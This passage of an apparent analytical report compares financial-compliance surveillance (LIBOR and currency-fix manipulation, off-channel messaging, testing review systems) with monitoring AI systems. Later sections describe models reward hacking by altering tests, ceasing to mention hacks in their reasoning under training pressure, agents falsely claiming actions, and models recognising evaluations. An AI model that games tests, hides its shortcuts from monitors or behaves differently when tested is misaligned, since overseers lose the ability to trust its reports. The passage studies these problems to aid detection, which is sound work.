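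The ban did not end the shooter's use of ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, despite having a system meant to catch repeat offenders. Once a company closes an account, it can no longer see what the user is planning there, which is a reason to decide about a referral at the time of the ban instead of waiting for more evidence.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, which now cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence but never discusses the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to check its detectors' thresholds periodically. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting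 law enforcement.

The victims' lawyers give a different account of the decision in 30 complaints filed on September 2, which Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. British Columbia's government has also sued, alleging that company leaders rejected a recommendation to refer the case. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*,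 noted in September that none of the allegations had been proven or tested in court.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If reviewers applied the old criteria correctly and the criteria were too narrow, rewriting them was the right response. If investigators recommended a referral and managers refused, better criteria would have made little difference, and the company would need to change who decides. A record of each recommendation, the final decision, who made it and why would show which account was correct. Any company that handles such cases should keep one, partly for its own protection.

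The threshold for reporting is also hard to set. Suppose a developer bans 2,000 accounts a month for violent content, and two belong to people who are planning an attack. If it reported all of them, police would get 999 mistaken reports for each correct one and would visit many harmless people, including novelists and angry teenagers. If the developer investigated first, and recognized 90 percent of the real planners while wrongly suspecting 5 percent of the others, there would be about 55 mistaken reports for each correct one. Police might well accept that ratio when lives are at stake, but users might stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them, including some whom it would have steered toward help. Requiring a stated target, means and date would cut the mistaken reports further, but would miss planners who keep those details to themselves.

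Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) may disclose a user's data in response to a government request if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. But police requests can't make up for a missed referral, because police request data on people they already suspect.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current steps. Trained staff assess each flag in context and can dismiss it, act on it or escalate it. A limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and the company notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban. The page describes no similar check on flags that reviewers dismiss, or on serious cases that investigators decide not to refer, where a second opinion would have mattered most in this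 case.

OpenAI has resisted some requests for information. It asked a British Columbia court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On December 5, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT made public. Their release should let outsiders judge how alarming the messages were. The court will also need OpenAI's internal records to learn who decided against calling the police, and why.

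## Finding misconduct that the review does not recognise or never sees

At Great Point and J.P. Morgan Securities, software flagged the problem, but people failed to act. Other misconduct never produces an alert. Between 2005 and 2013, traders at large banks tried to manipulate interest and exchange rates, often in messages that their employers stored, but for years nobody recognised what the messages meant. In later cases, employees did business on personal phones, so their firms had no messages to examine.

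### Requests for a higher or lower LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a daily estimate of what banks paid to borrow from each other. It determined payments on trillions of dollars of contracts. For the dollar rate, 16 banks each submitted a figure, and LIBOR was the average after the four highest and four lowest were dropped. At Barclays, the employees who chose the bank's figure, called submitters, were supposed to consider only the cost of borrowing. The bank's derivatives traders, who gained or lost money when LIBOR moved, asked the submitters to adjust the figure.

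The *Final Notice* on Barclays (2012) from the FSA, the FCA's predecessor, records at least 173 requests about the dollar rate between January 2005 and May 2009, and dozens more about the yen rate and EURIBOR, the euro equivalent. One trader wrote, "High 1m and high 3m if poss please," referring to the one-month and three-month rates. A submitter answered another request with "Done…for you big boy." The traders made little effort to hide what they were doing. At least one shouted across the desk to check that colleagues had no conflicting preference, and another set calendar reminders to make requests.

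A tiny change was worth a lot of money. One trader mentioned about $80 billion of contracts that depended on a single day's three-month rate. For each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), three months' interest on that sum changes by

$80 billion × 0.0001 × 0.25 = $2 million.

If Barclays moved its figure by one basis point and stayed among the middle eight, the average moved by an eighth of a basis point, which was worth $250,000 to the desk.

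The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were not, and the rest were unclear. Some of the 70 percent would presumably have been consistent without any request, so the submitters' own words are better evidence that the requests had an effect. One wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting."

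Barclays did not regard LIBOR as a significant risk. It had no controls specific to its submissions until December 2009, and began checking for anomalous ones only in April 2010. These findings concern checks on the submissions, so they don't show that a detector scanned the emails and missed them. But a typical word list probably would have missed them. "High" and "3m" are common in traders' ordinary email, and asking for a high rate is a violation only because of who receives the request. A rule based on who is writing to whom, such as flagging every message from a derivatives trader to a submitter, would have worked better. In June 2010, Barclays restricted advance discussion of each submission to the people responsible for it and their managers, which makes such a rule easy to write.

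Employees did raise concerns, and LIBOR issues reached the compliance department three times in 2007 and 2008. In September 2007, after a senior manager pointed out the conflict of interest between traders and submitters, compliance considered separating them but decided it was unnecessary, and did not question the submitters. That December, a submitter warned that Barclays and other banks appeared to be contributing "patently false rates." This warning concerned different misconduct, in which managers had told submitters during the financial crisis to lower their figures so that the press would not think the bank was in trouble. Compliance told the FSA about concerns over other banks' figures, but did not reveal that managers were overruling Barclays' own submitter.

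Outsiders could also see that something was wrong by comparing each bank's public submissions with other signs of its borrowing costs. The Wall Street Journal reported bankers' doubts about the rate in April 2008. Investigators probably found the traders' requests, which had started three years earlier, in stored messages while looking into the crisis-era submissions. Barclays settled in June 2012 for £59.5 million with the FSA and $200 million with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2012).

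### Currency traders in shared chat rooms

Clients often ask a bank to buy or sell currency at "the fix," a benchmark exchange rate set at a particular time each day. A bank that has agreed to sell euros at the fix has to buy them in the market. It profits if it buys them for less than the fix, so it gains from pushing the fix up after it has started buying. Traders at rival banks used chat rooms to tell each other about their clients' orders and coordinate their trading.

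The FCA describes one such day at Citi, whose clients had placed net orders to buy €83 million. A trader at another firm removed a sell order that would have pulled the rate down, then wrote, "u shud be nice and clear to mangle." Citi raised the amount it would buy to €542 million, made 73 percent of all purchases on a major trading platform in the 33 seconds around the fix, and earned $99,000.

Clients were unlikely to notice this. If the fix was 0.0002 dollars too high, a client buying €10 million paid $2,000 extra and could not distinguish that from an ordinary market movement.

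Four of the banks differed in how they monitored chats, but each also had a warning from another source:

| Bank | Monitoring of traders' chats | Other warning |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Automated in London from July 2011 | Client reported a leak in August 2011 |
| RBS | Very limited, from January 2010 | Clients complained in 2010 and 2012 |
| JPMorgan | Only for money laundering and wall-crossing | Staff asked in March 2012 whether they could share information |
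| UBS | None for traders in Zurich | Whistleblowers raised concerns on five occasions from November 2010 |

Wall-crossing means giving someone outside a deal team confidential information about the deal. JPMorgan is the clearest case because the FCA found that the bank monitored its London traders' chats only for other purposes. UBS could not have detected anything in chats it did not monitor.

Citi and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had monitoring in place, but it missed the messages, and the reason can only be inferred. Jargon probably contributed. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) on RBS reports that traders called moving opposing orders out of the way "clearing the decks" and used code words for clients. As with the lawyers' searches for an "accident," someone who didn't know these expressions would not have searched for them. The reviewers may also have lacked a standard to apply. The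 FCA found that RBS's policies were general and had few practical examples, so even a reviewer who read the chats might not have known that they broke a rule. Some managers knew about the misconduct or took part in it, which made it less likely that anyone on the desk would explain it to compliance.

Each bank also monitored currency trades, but had not designed that monitoring to identify this behavior. The banks had both the traders' messages and their trades but failed to connect them.

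Press reports seem to have exposed the conduct. Bloomberg News reported in June 2013 that traders were rigging currency benchmarks, and the FCA's *Final Notices 2014/15* list October 14, 2013 as the date it opened its cases. RBS had promptly reported its traders' behavior to the regulator. In November 2014, the FCA fined Citi, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS and UBS a total of £1.115 billion, and the CFTC imposed penalties of more than $1.4 billion on the same five banks. In 2015, the FCA fined Barclays £284 million, the largest fine it or its predecessor had imposed. The UK findings cover attempts to manipulate rates and potential harm to clients, but do not establish how far each attempt moved the rate.

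### Messages on personal phones

Restricting a recorded channel can push conversations elsewhere. In August 2012, RBS banned its traders from permanent chats with other firms. The number of chat rooms fell, but the FCA found that some traders exploited exceptions to the ban. Employees who want more privacy can also use their own phones. Unlike the accidental capture failures at LPL and Santander, the resulting gaps in the record tend to be the conversations that people prefer to keep private.

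In December 2021, US regulators began a long series of cases against firms that had not kept employees' business messages. The SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million, and the CFTC fined JPMorgan businesses $75 million, because employees had discussed business in unsaved texts, WhatsApp messages and personal emails. Some of the supervisors responsible for preventing this had done it themselves. In September 2022, 16 more firms agreed to pay the SEC over $1.1 billion, and the CFTC announced penalties of over $710 million the same day. By January 2025, when 12 firms agreed to pay about $63 million, the SEC's total had reached roughly $2.3 billion and the CFTC's was more than $1.1 billion. J.P. Morgan Securities and the 16 firms admitted the facts in the SEC's orders, which firms rarely do in FINRA settlements.

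Both agencies then changed direction. The CFTC reorganized its enforcement staff in February 2025 to focus on fraud and on helping victims. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman that April, also made fraud and manipulation the priority. When it announced its enforcement results for fiscal 2025, the SEC criticized its earlier recordkeeping cases, saying they had identified no direct harm to investors.

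Firms still have to keep business messages, and FINRA still brings cases when they don't. It found that Benjamin F. Edwards, a St. Louis brokerage, had failed to retain at least 3,560 text messages, and it has also disciplined Prime Number Capital over off-channel communications. Such counts are normally minimums, because investigators can count only the messages they recover from someone's phone.

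### Whether the missing records hurt customers

The SEC's criticism has some merit. The orders penalised firms for failing to keep and supervise messages, and seldom alleged that a message had cost a customer money. Many of the missing texts were probably as routine as the marketing emails in the H2C case. Penalties in the billions are hard to justify on the grounds of harm when nobody has shown that harm.

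The usual reply is that nobody can show the harm without the records. The currency cases support this. Investigators who had only the trades would have seen that Citi bought a lot of euros before the fix, and Citi could have offered an innocent explanation. The chats revealed that traders at five firms had planned the buying together. Missing messages can also obstruct investigations of other misconduct, and the SEC said that J.P. Morgan Securities' record-keeping failures had affected several SEC investigations.

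But this reply would justify any penalty, however harmless the missing messages were. The recovered messages are better evidence. In the 2022 cases, firms collected business messages from the personal phones of a sample of employees. If many had revealed fraud, the SEC would presumably have brought fraud charges, but it rarely did. That suggests most off-channel messages were harmless, though anyone with something to hide had a reason to delete their messages before the firm collected them.

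It seems reasonable to punish firms for losing evidence even when nobody can prove harm, but the size of the fines does not measure how much misconduct took place on personal phones. A firm deciding how much to spend on the problem would learn more by asking a random sample of staff for their business texts and reading them.

### Searching old messages again

The FSA could count requests from January 2005 because the messages still existed. A firm that kept messages only for the three years required of US brokers could have deleted a January 2005 email in January 2008, three months before the Journal's article. A firm should therefore keep its archive for longer than its past problems took to emerge.

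A lookback works best in rounds. Suppose investigators start with the request for a "high 1m and high 3m." They first read everything the trader and the submitter wrote to each other around the date of the request, and learn that traders also talk about "fixings" and "resets" and that a second trader is making requests. They then search for the new words and the new person, and continue until a round produces nothing new. Finally, they read a random sample of the remaining messages to estimate how much they have missed.

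Knowing who was involved keeps the work manageable. A search for "fixing" might return 200,000 messages from a bank's archive, with only 3,000 of them sent from derivatives traders to submitters. At two minutes each, one person could read those 3,000 in about three weeks.

Investigators also have to decide what to count. The FSA counted a message asking for a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate as two requests. It usually counted a message asking for a "high" rate without naming a period as three. The 173 requests therefore came from fewer than 173 conversations, and counting emails would have given a lower figure for the same conduct. A firm that wants to compare lookbacks should write down its counting rule.

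The hardest decision is how widely to search. After the Barclays settlement, the other banks checked whether they had similar problems. JPMorgan looked for benchmarks resembling LIBOR, but its review did not include the two main currency fixes, according to the FCA. The fixes looked different because they come from actual trades, whereas banks submit figures for LIBOR, but the traders' incentive was nearly the same. Reviewers conducting a lookback should start by asking who else could profit from the same kind of conduct, even if the process involved is different.

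An AI company faces the same choice when it finds a fault in one prompt template. If a chatbot promised refunds because of an instruction to keep customers happy, the company should search the output of every template with a similar instruction, including templates that have nothing to do with refunds.

Developers who delete most conversations for privacy reasons can keep a small random sample for longer. If a model gives 100 million answers a year, a 1 percent sample contains a million. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in that sample, enough to establish when the fault began and which version caused it. But the company could identify only about 1 percent of the affected customers, so a business that may have to compensate people needs the full record.

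### Trades, complaints and questions

A trading record can reveal conduct that looks innocent in the text. The FCA gives one detailed example for each bank, in which traders increased the amount they would trade at the fix beyond what their existing orders required:

| Bank | Net orders for the fix | Increased to | Ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | €83 million | €542 million | 6.5 | $99,000 |
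| JPMorgan | €105 million | €278 million | 2.6 | $33,000 |
| UBS | €86 million | €211 million | 2.5 | $513,000 |
| RBS | £202 million | £399 million | 2.0 | $615,000 |

A rule that flagged any ratio above 1.5 would have caught all four. But a regulator chose these examples, so they don't show how many manipulated fixes the rule would miss or how many honest trades it would flag. For instance, a bank may have its own reasons to buy euros that day.

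The rule would still be useful for choosing which chats to read. Suppose a bank trades at 2,500 fixes a year and its traders try to manipulate 25 of them. A trade rule that flags 20 of those, along with 5 percent of the honest ones, selects about 144 fixes, or about three a week. If a reviewer read the half hour of chat before each, about one in seven would contain a violation, compared with one in 100 if the reviewer picked fixes at random. The reviewer also wouldn't need to know the traders' slang beforehand, because the chats are selected by trades rather than by keywords.

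Complaints and whistleblower reports are much rarer than alerts, and each is more likely to matter. The FCA found that UBS did not adequately investigate its whistleblowers' concerns, including that traders were disclosing clients' confidential information and trading improperly with outsiders. Although some whistleblower reports are mistaken or malicious, and these ones did not name the outsiders, the bank could have read the desk's chats for a few weeks with little effort.

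Citi acted on its client's report by dismissing the trader and reminding staff about confidentiality. The FCA considered this inadequate because Citi did not deal with the wider risk of traders sharing information in chat rooms. When a client reports a leak that the monitoring missed, the firm should also find out why no alert appeared.

Questions to compliance can be a sign of misconduct, but they are easily overlooked. An RBS trader questioned in November 2011 whether sharing information with other firms was inappropriate. When someone asked much the same in March 2012, JPMorgan's compliance staff gave sound advice, but the FCA found no record that they shared that advice more widely. People seldom ask whether a practice is allowed unless they have seen somebody do it. A firm could keep a list of such questions and search the archive for each practice.

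Records outside the archive can also point to off-channel messages. If a broker placed trades for 40 customers last month and the archive contains conversations with only five of them, the rest must have given their instructions some other way. They may have phoned or come to the office, so the gap doesn't prove a violation, but it is a reason to ask. Customers' complaints sometimes include screenshots of texts that the firm has never seen.

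An AI agent's log of its actions is the equivalent of the trading record. Suppose an agent tells a customer, "I've cancelled the payment," but never sent the instruction. No detector can find the error by reading that sentence, because an agent that had cancelled the payment would write the same thing. Software can find it by comparing each claimed action with the payment system's records. Repeat contacts can also help reviewers find errors. If customers who ask about transfers come back twice as often as others, reviewers should read those conversations even if none was flagged.

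### When a model stops writing about its shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use software to check it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. The team found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and output.

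If a developer uses the same monitor in training and gives the model a lower score whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Training may reinforce both behaviours.

Google described a case of this in October 2026, when it released safety information about its Gemini 4 Argon model. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details. In one training run, a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Wording related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and features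 of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26 percent increase brought the total to 126. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought hacking had declined.

Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the grader's access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But it was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

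The result resembles what happens when a firm disciplines employees for what they write. If a bank punishes every trader who types "fixing," the word may disappear from its archive while the requests continue. In both settings, it is safer to act on the conduct than on the words. A developer who learns from a model's reasoning that it has altered a test should make the tests impossible to alter and leave the reasoning out of the score, so that the monitor remains useful for finding the next problem.

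The comparison with employees has limits. A broker who moves a conversation to a private app usually knows the rule and decides to avoid it. Google's figures show that training changed what the model wrote, but not that the model was trying to hide anything. Google also still had all of the model's text, although the text had become less informative, so the case is more like the traders' unrecognized requests than the missing WhatsApp messages.

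The remedies also differ. An investigator may find a deleted text on the recipient's phone, but cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote down. The developer can still test whether the finished code works, however. It can also give the model the same task a thousand times, with and without the penalty, and count the shortcuts. Barclays could not run a similar experiment to learn what its submitters would have done in 2006 if nobody had asked them for a low rate.

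## Testing the review system and proving that it works

A firm has to prove to regulators that it reviewed its messages. It also needs to know whether the review catches violations, which is harder to show. Great Point's staff recorded a decision on each of the 130 misleading emails its system flagged, so the firm had evidence of review even though the review had caught none of them.

### What counts as evidence of review

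In its 2007 guidance, FINRA set the minimum record of a review as who reviewed which message, when, and with what result. It also told firms to remind reviewers that merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. Because software records only clicks, a log can be complete without showing whether anyone read the messages. If it shows a supervisor opening 400 emails in ten minutes and marking each one as reviewed, the supervisor had an average of 1.5 seconds for each.

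For the broker's email promising that a note "can't lose", the record might look like either of these:

| Field | Weak record | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Friday batch | The email's identification number |
| Reviewer | Compliance | The name of the person who read it |
| Date | Day the file was opened | Day and time of the decision |
| Result | Reviewed | Promises no loss; sent to principal; customer called the next day |

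An examiner can check the useful record by calling the customer. The weak one leaves nothing to check.

Under Rule 3110, a firm's records must also show who prepared and who reviewed each outgoing message. No person prepares a chatbot's answer, so a firm could record the model version, the prompt template and the employee responsible for the chatbot. For messages that nobody reads, the surveillance system's log is the evidence of review, so it should also record which version of the lexicon or model checked them. If the firm later finds that a version failed to check attachments for three weeks, it will know which messages to check again.

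Good records don't protect a firm whose review is poor. FINRA warned in 2007 that its guidance was not a safe harbor, so a firm that follows it can still face a finding that its supervision was deficient.

### Work done by vendors and delegates

A principal who delegates message review to unlicensed staff has to make sure they do it properly and keep evidence of that supervision. The firm should be able to show that every reviewer has enough knowledge, experience and training. FINRA's examples include licenses, degrees and years in the industry. These mean little for a language model, so the closest equivalent is probably its results on messages that experts have labeled under the firm's own rules.

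A supervisor is equally responsible when software does the review. In its 2014 notice, FINRA calls the use of electronic surveillance tools "a direct exercise of supervision" by the supervisor, even when a delegate operates them. A supervisor whose AI judge clears a misleading email is therefore in much the same position as one who read the email and approved it.

FINRA also expects a firm to evaluate a vendor carefully before hiring it and to keep monitoring how well the service works. A vendor that claims 95 percent recall has usually measured it on its own test messages. During a trial, the firm can run 200 of its own known violations through the product, which doesn't require knowing how the product works. If the product flags 130 of them, its recall on those messages is 65 percent.

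### The annual test under Rule 3120

Rule 3120 requires each firm to name one or more principals who test whether its supervisory procedures are reasonably designed and change them where necessary. At least once a year, they must send senior management a report on the results and any changes. If the firm had gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous year, the report must also give the number of customer complaints and internal investigations that the firm reported to FINRA, and discuss the firm's compliance work in areas such as supervision and sales practices.

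To learn whether the review works, a tester has to give it violations and see whether it catches them. Raymond James did less than this, and went years without periodically testing its word list. Checking the paperwork is not enough, because a tester could confirm that the procedures name a reviewer, that a word list exists and that every branch manager has signed a quarterly form, even at a firm whose reviewers close alerts unread.

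A yearly test is also infrequent for AI. If a provider updates its model every month, the test covers one version in twelve.

### Planting violations

A planted violation is an invented message that a tester sends through the firm's ordinary channels to see how far it gets through review. This tests the whole process, including the reviewers, whereas running a detector on a file of labeled messages tests only the detector.

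The tester can base the test messages on the firm's past cases, other firms' disciplinary cases and real complaints, and vary the wording. Some should be harmless messages that resemble violations, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score. Test messages addressed to customers should go to test mailboxes so that they mislead nobody. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of test messages and step in before an invented email leads the firm to discipline a broker or report a suspicious transaction to the Treasury.

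Suppose a firm plants 150 violations of three kinds, and all of them reach the archive:

| Planted violation | Sent | Flagged | Escalated | Acted on in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised return | 50 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Customer complaint | 50 | 24 | 22 | 21 |
| Wrong fee | 50 | 42 | 19 | 18 |
| Total | 150 | 111 | 82 | 79 |

Overall, the firm acted in time on 53 percent of the violations, but a manager would need the results for each type of violation to know what to fix. The detector missed 26 of the 50 complaints, so the firm needs better entries or training examples for complaints. It flagged most of the wrong fees, but reviewers closed 23 of those 42 alerts, perhaps because they couldn't see the current fee schedule. Putting the schedule on their screens might help with those alerts, whereas a better detector would not. The firm can leave its handling of promised returns alone for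 now.

Fifty messages of each kind are enough to reveal a large fault but not a small one. The detector flagged 48 percent of the complaints, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The difference between 45 flagged promises and 42 flagged fees could easily be due to chance. The firm would have to plant four times as many messages to halve the margin of error.

Planting a few violations every day is better than planting them all on one test day. Reviewers notice more violations when violations are common, so a day with 150 planted violations would measure how reviewers perform when they are unusually alert. At three a day, planting all 150 takes ten weeks.

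Planted messages measure how well the system catches the kinds of violations the tester thought of. Real violations may look different, so the firm still has to estimate the system's recall by reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages.

### Rechecking closed alerts and testing changes

FINRA's 2007 guidance suggests that legal or compliance staff reread emails that line supervisors have already reviewed, for example after problems at a branch or as part of a routine branch inspection. The results are easy to misread. Suppose reviewers handle 20,000 alerts in a month, escalate 300 real violations and close the other 19,700 alerts. A second reader rechecks 400 of the closed alerts at random and finds four violations among them. The firm could report that 99 percent of its closures were correct. But 1 percent of 19,700 is 197 violations, so the reviewers recognized only about 60 percent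 of the violations in front of them:

300 ÷ (300 + 197) = 0.60.

This estimate is based on only four cases, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500. Even 50 would justify rechecking more.

After every change to the lexicon, the model or the model's instructions, the firm should compare the old and new results on its fixed set of labeled messages, one message at a time. Suppose the old version of a detector caught 156 of 200 violations and the new one catches 160. That net gain of four could consist of 16 new catches and 12 new misses. If ten of the 12 misses are complaints, the firm should fix the problem before switching, or run both versions for a while. The set needs harmless messages too, because a new version that flags three times as many of them will overwhelm the reviewers.

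Whoever adjusts the detector should not see all of these messages. Otherwise they may gradually tune it to the test, and its score will rise while its performance on real messages stays the same. The firm can hold back half of the set and replace some of the messages every few months.

When a firm adds a product, it needs to write new test messages and rerun the old ones. A broker that starts offering options needs examples of misleading claims about options, and a firm whose chatbot becomes able to move money needs to test what the chatbot does as well as what it writes.

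Changes inside the firm can also remove something from review by accident. According to FINRA's description of an April 2026 settlement, Barclays Capital sometimes reused dormant trading accounts without removing a code that marked them as market makers' accounts. The firm then relied on an exemption for market makers to sell shares short without first locating shares to borrow. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case concerned trades, but a mailbox could likewise keep an exemption from review when it passes from a low-risk team to a sales desk.

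### Who should run the tests

People who test their own work tend to test what they already thought of. Someone who left "no downside" off the word list is unlikely to plant a test message containing it. People also have a reason to want their own work to pass.

Brentwood Capital Advisors, a Nashville brokerage, had the officer responsible for its anti-money-laundering compliance conduct the 2019 test of that compliance. FINRA found that this test was not independent and that the firm had no independent test between 2018 and 2023. Brentwood settled in April 2026, paying $45,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The case also covered its failure to identify and verify the owners of at least 15 corporate customers, which an independent tester might well have noticed.

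Rule 3110 applies a similar principle to branch inspections. People who work at a branch, or report to someone who does, generally may not inspect it, but staff of a separate compliance department may. A large firm can apply the same rule to the people who check its detectors. A small firm can hire a consultant or trade testers with another small firm. A vendor's test of its own product has the same weakness as Brentwood's.

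### MCAP's outdated tests

An independent test is still of little use if it examines the wrong period. MCAP, the trading firm that let some of its principals review their own messages, also had to test its anti-money-laundering program every calendar year. According to FINRA, it ran no test in 2021 or 2022, and its 2023 and 2024 tests assessed the program as it had existed in 2020 and 2021. Those tests didn't account for the growth of MCAP's bond business since then, or for changes in how the firm supervised trading for suspicious activity. MCAP paid a $15,000 fine, again without admitting or denying the findings, and its 2025 test covered the program through the end of 2024.

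A test of old data may reveal past violations that the firm can still correct, but MCAP's managers could not learn from it whether their current checks worked.

MCAP's tests were about three years out of date, but a test of an AI system can become outdated much faster. If a firm tests its chatbot in March and the provider replaces the model in May, the test results describe a system the firm no longer uses. Firms should therefore record which versions of the model, instructions and detector each test covered, and stop relying on the results when any of them changes.

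### Model risk management in banking

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan or which payments look fraudulent. Their methods for keeping a faulty or misused model from causing losses are called model risk management.

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk management, a 2011 letter called SR 11-7. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

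Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank normally validates a model before using it, checking whether its design makes sense and whether it performs as expected. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until these checks are complete. Validation also includes comparing the model's output with actual outcomes. For a detector, that would mean comparing its flags with experts' decisions on the same messages.

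Users also need to know the model's limits. A firm might record that its detector works only in English, cannot read attachments and has not been tested on conversations longer than ten turns. The guidance warns that risk increases when a firm uses a model beyond its intended purpose, as Merrill Lynch did when it used a banking word list on brokerage customers. The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because the bank's products and customers change.

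The last element is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. Influence is probably the easiest to overlook. A tester who finds that a chatbot misstates fees can't provide effective challenge if they can only write a memo to the manager who wants to launch it.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore seems to cover a trained classifier but not a simple lexicon or a prompted language model. It is not binding even where it applies. The regulators say they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion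 in assets.

In April, the OCC said the three regulators planned to ask for public comment on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. That request did not appear to be public by December 5, 2026. The OCC has given its examiners a framework for AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a presidential order. OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative AI and agents. It suggests judging a system by the possible consequences of failure rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

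Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards for banks. The framework treats some principles of model risk management as potentially instructive, but lets banks adapt them to systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same question or depend on a vendor's updates. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A chatbot that is right 99.9 percent of the time may still be unacceptable if it tells customers to sell everything in the few cases where it is wrong.

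### Supervising the model instead of the message

A model-risk specialist, commenting in a personal capacity on FINRA's proposal to relax pre-use approval, wants brokers to apply this discipline to AI-generated communications. The specialist argues that reading a letter is a reasonable control when a person drafts it, but that reading any one of 10,000 letters a model drafts achieves almost nothing, so the firm should supervise the model instead.

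Before launch, the firm would test the model against FINRA's content standards, looking for prohibited claims, misleading performance figures and missing risk disclosures. It would then monitor live output for the same failures, with set thresholds for escalation. People would read every message with serious consequences, such as those about complex products, and sample the rest. Staff independent of the business would assess the system and document its known failures so that an examiner could judge the controls.

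Much of this is right, because a model's errors repeat. If a reviewer corrects only individual answers from a faulty template, more faulty answers will appear the next day. Correcting the template stops the error for everyone. This is more reliable than retraining a broker who misstates fees, since the firm can't be sure the broker won't do it again.

The letter is less convincing when it presents SR 26-2 as an established discipline that firms can adopt as is. A broker can borrow its principles, but the guidance excludes the systems in question, and a bank may depart from it without criticism. FINRA would have to write its own requirements if it wanted enforceable ones.

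There are also good reasons to keep reading messages. Tests before launch contain only the situations that someone anticipated. OpenAI, for instance, checked real answers and found that its simulation had badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator. Model risk management itself calls for comparing a model's output with real outcomes, which a firm can hardly do for a chatbot unless a person or program reads what it wrote. And while one message in 10,000 reveals little, finding no violations in a random sample of a few thousand makes a high violation rate very unlikely.

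A validated model can still harm individual customers. If it gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, ten of every 10,000 customers receive a bad answer, and the firm has to find those answers to correct them. Customers also write complaints and instructions in their own words, and Rule 3110 requires the firm to look for these however well its chatbot performs.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to divide the work. A firm with a fixed number of reviewers should probably move some of them from reviewing low-risk flags to testing the model before each release. It should still have people read recommendations, incoming complaints and a random sample of everything else.

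### When a model recognizes a test

A planted message tests reviewers fairly only if they treat it like any other. A reviewer who notices that the sender has no earlier emails may guess that the message is a test and read it more carefully than usual. AI systems can also recognize tests, and when they do, the results are a poor guide to how they behave with real customers.

Testing the review system matters more as other checks become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute, a government body, bases this on its tests of models before release. The paper describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

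Developers have begun to measure how often models recognize that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the model's behavior changed as a result, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

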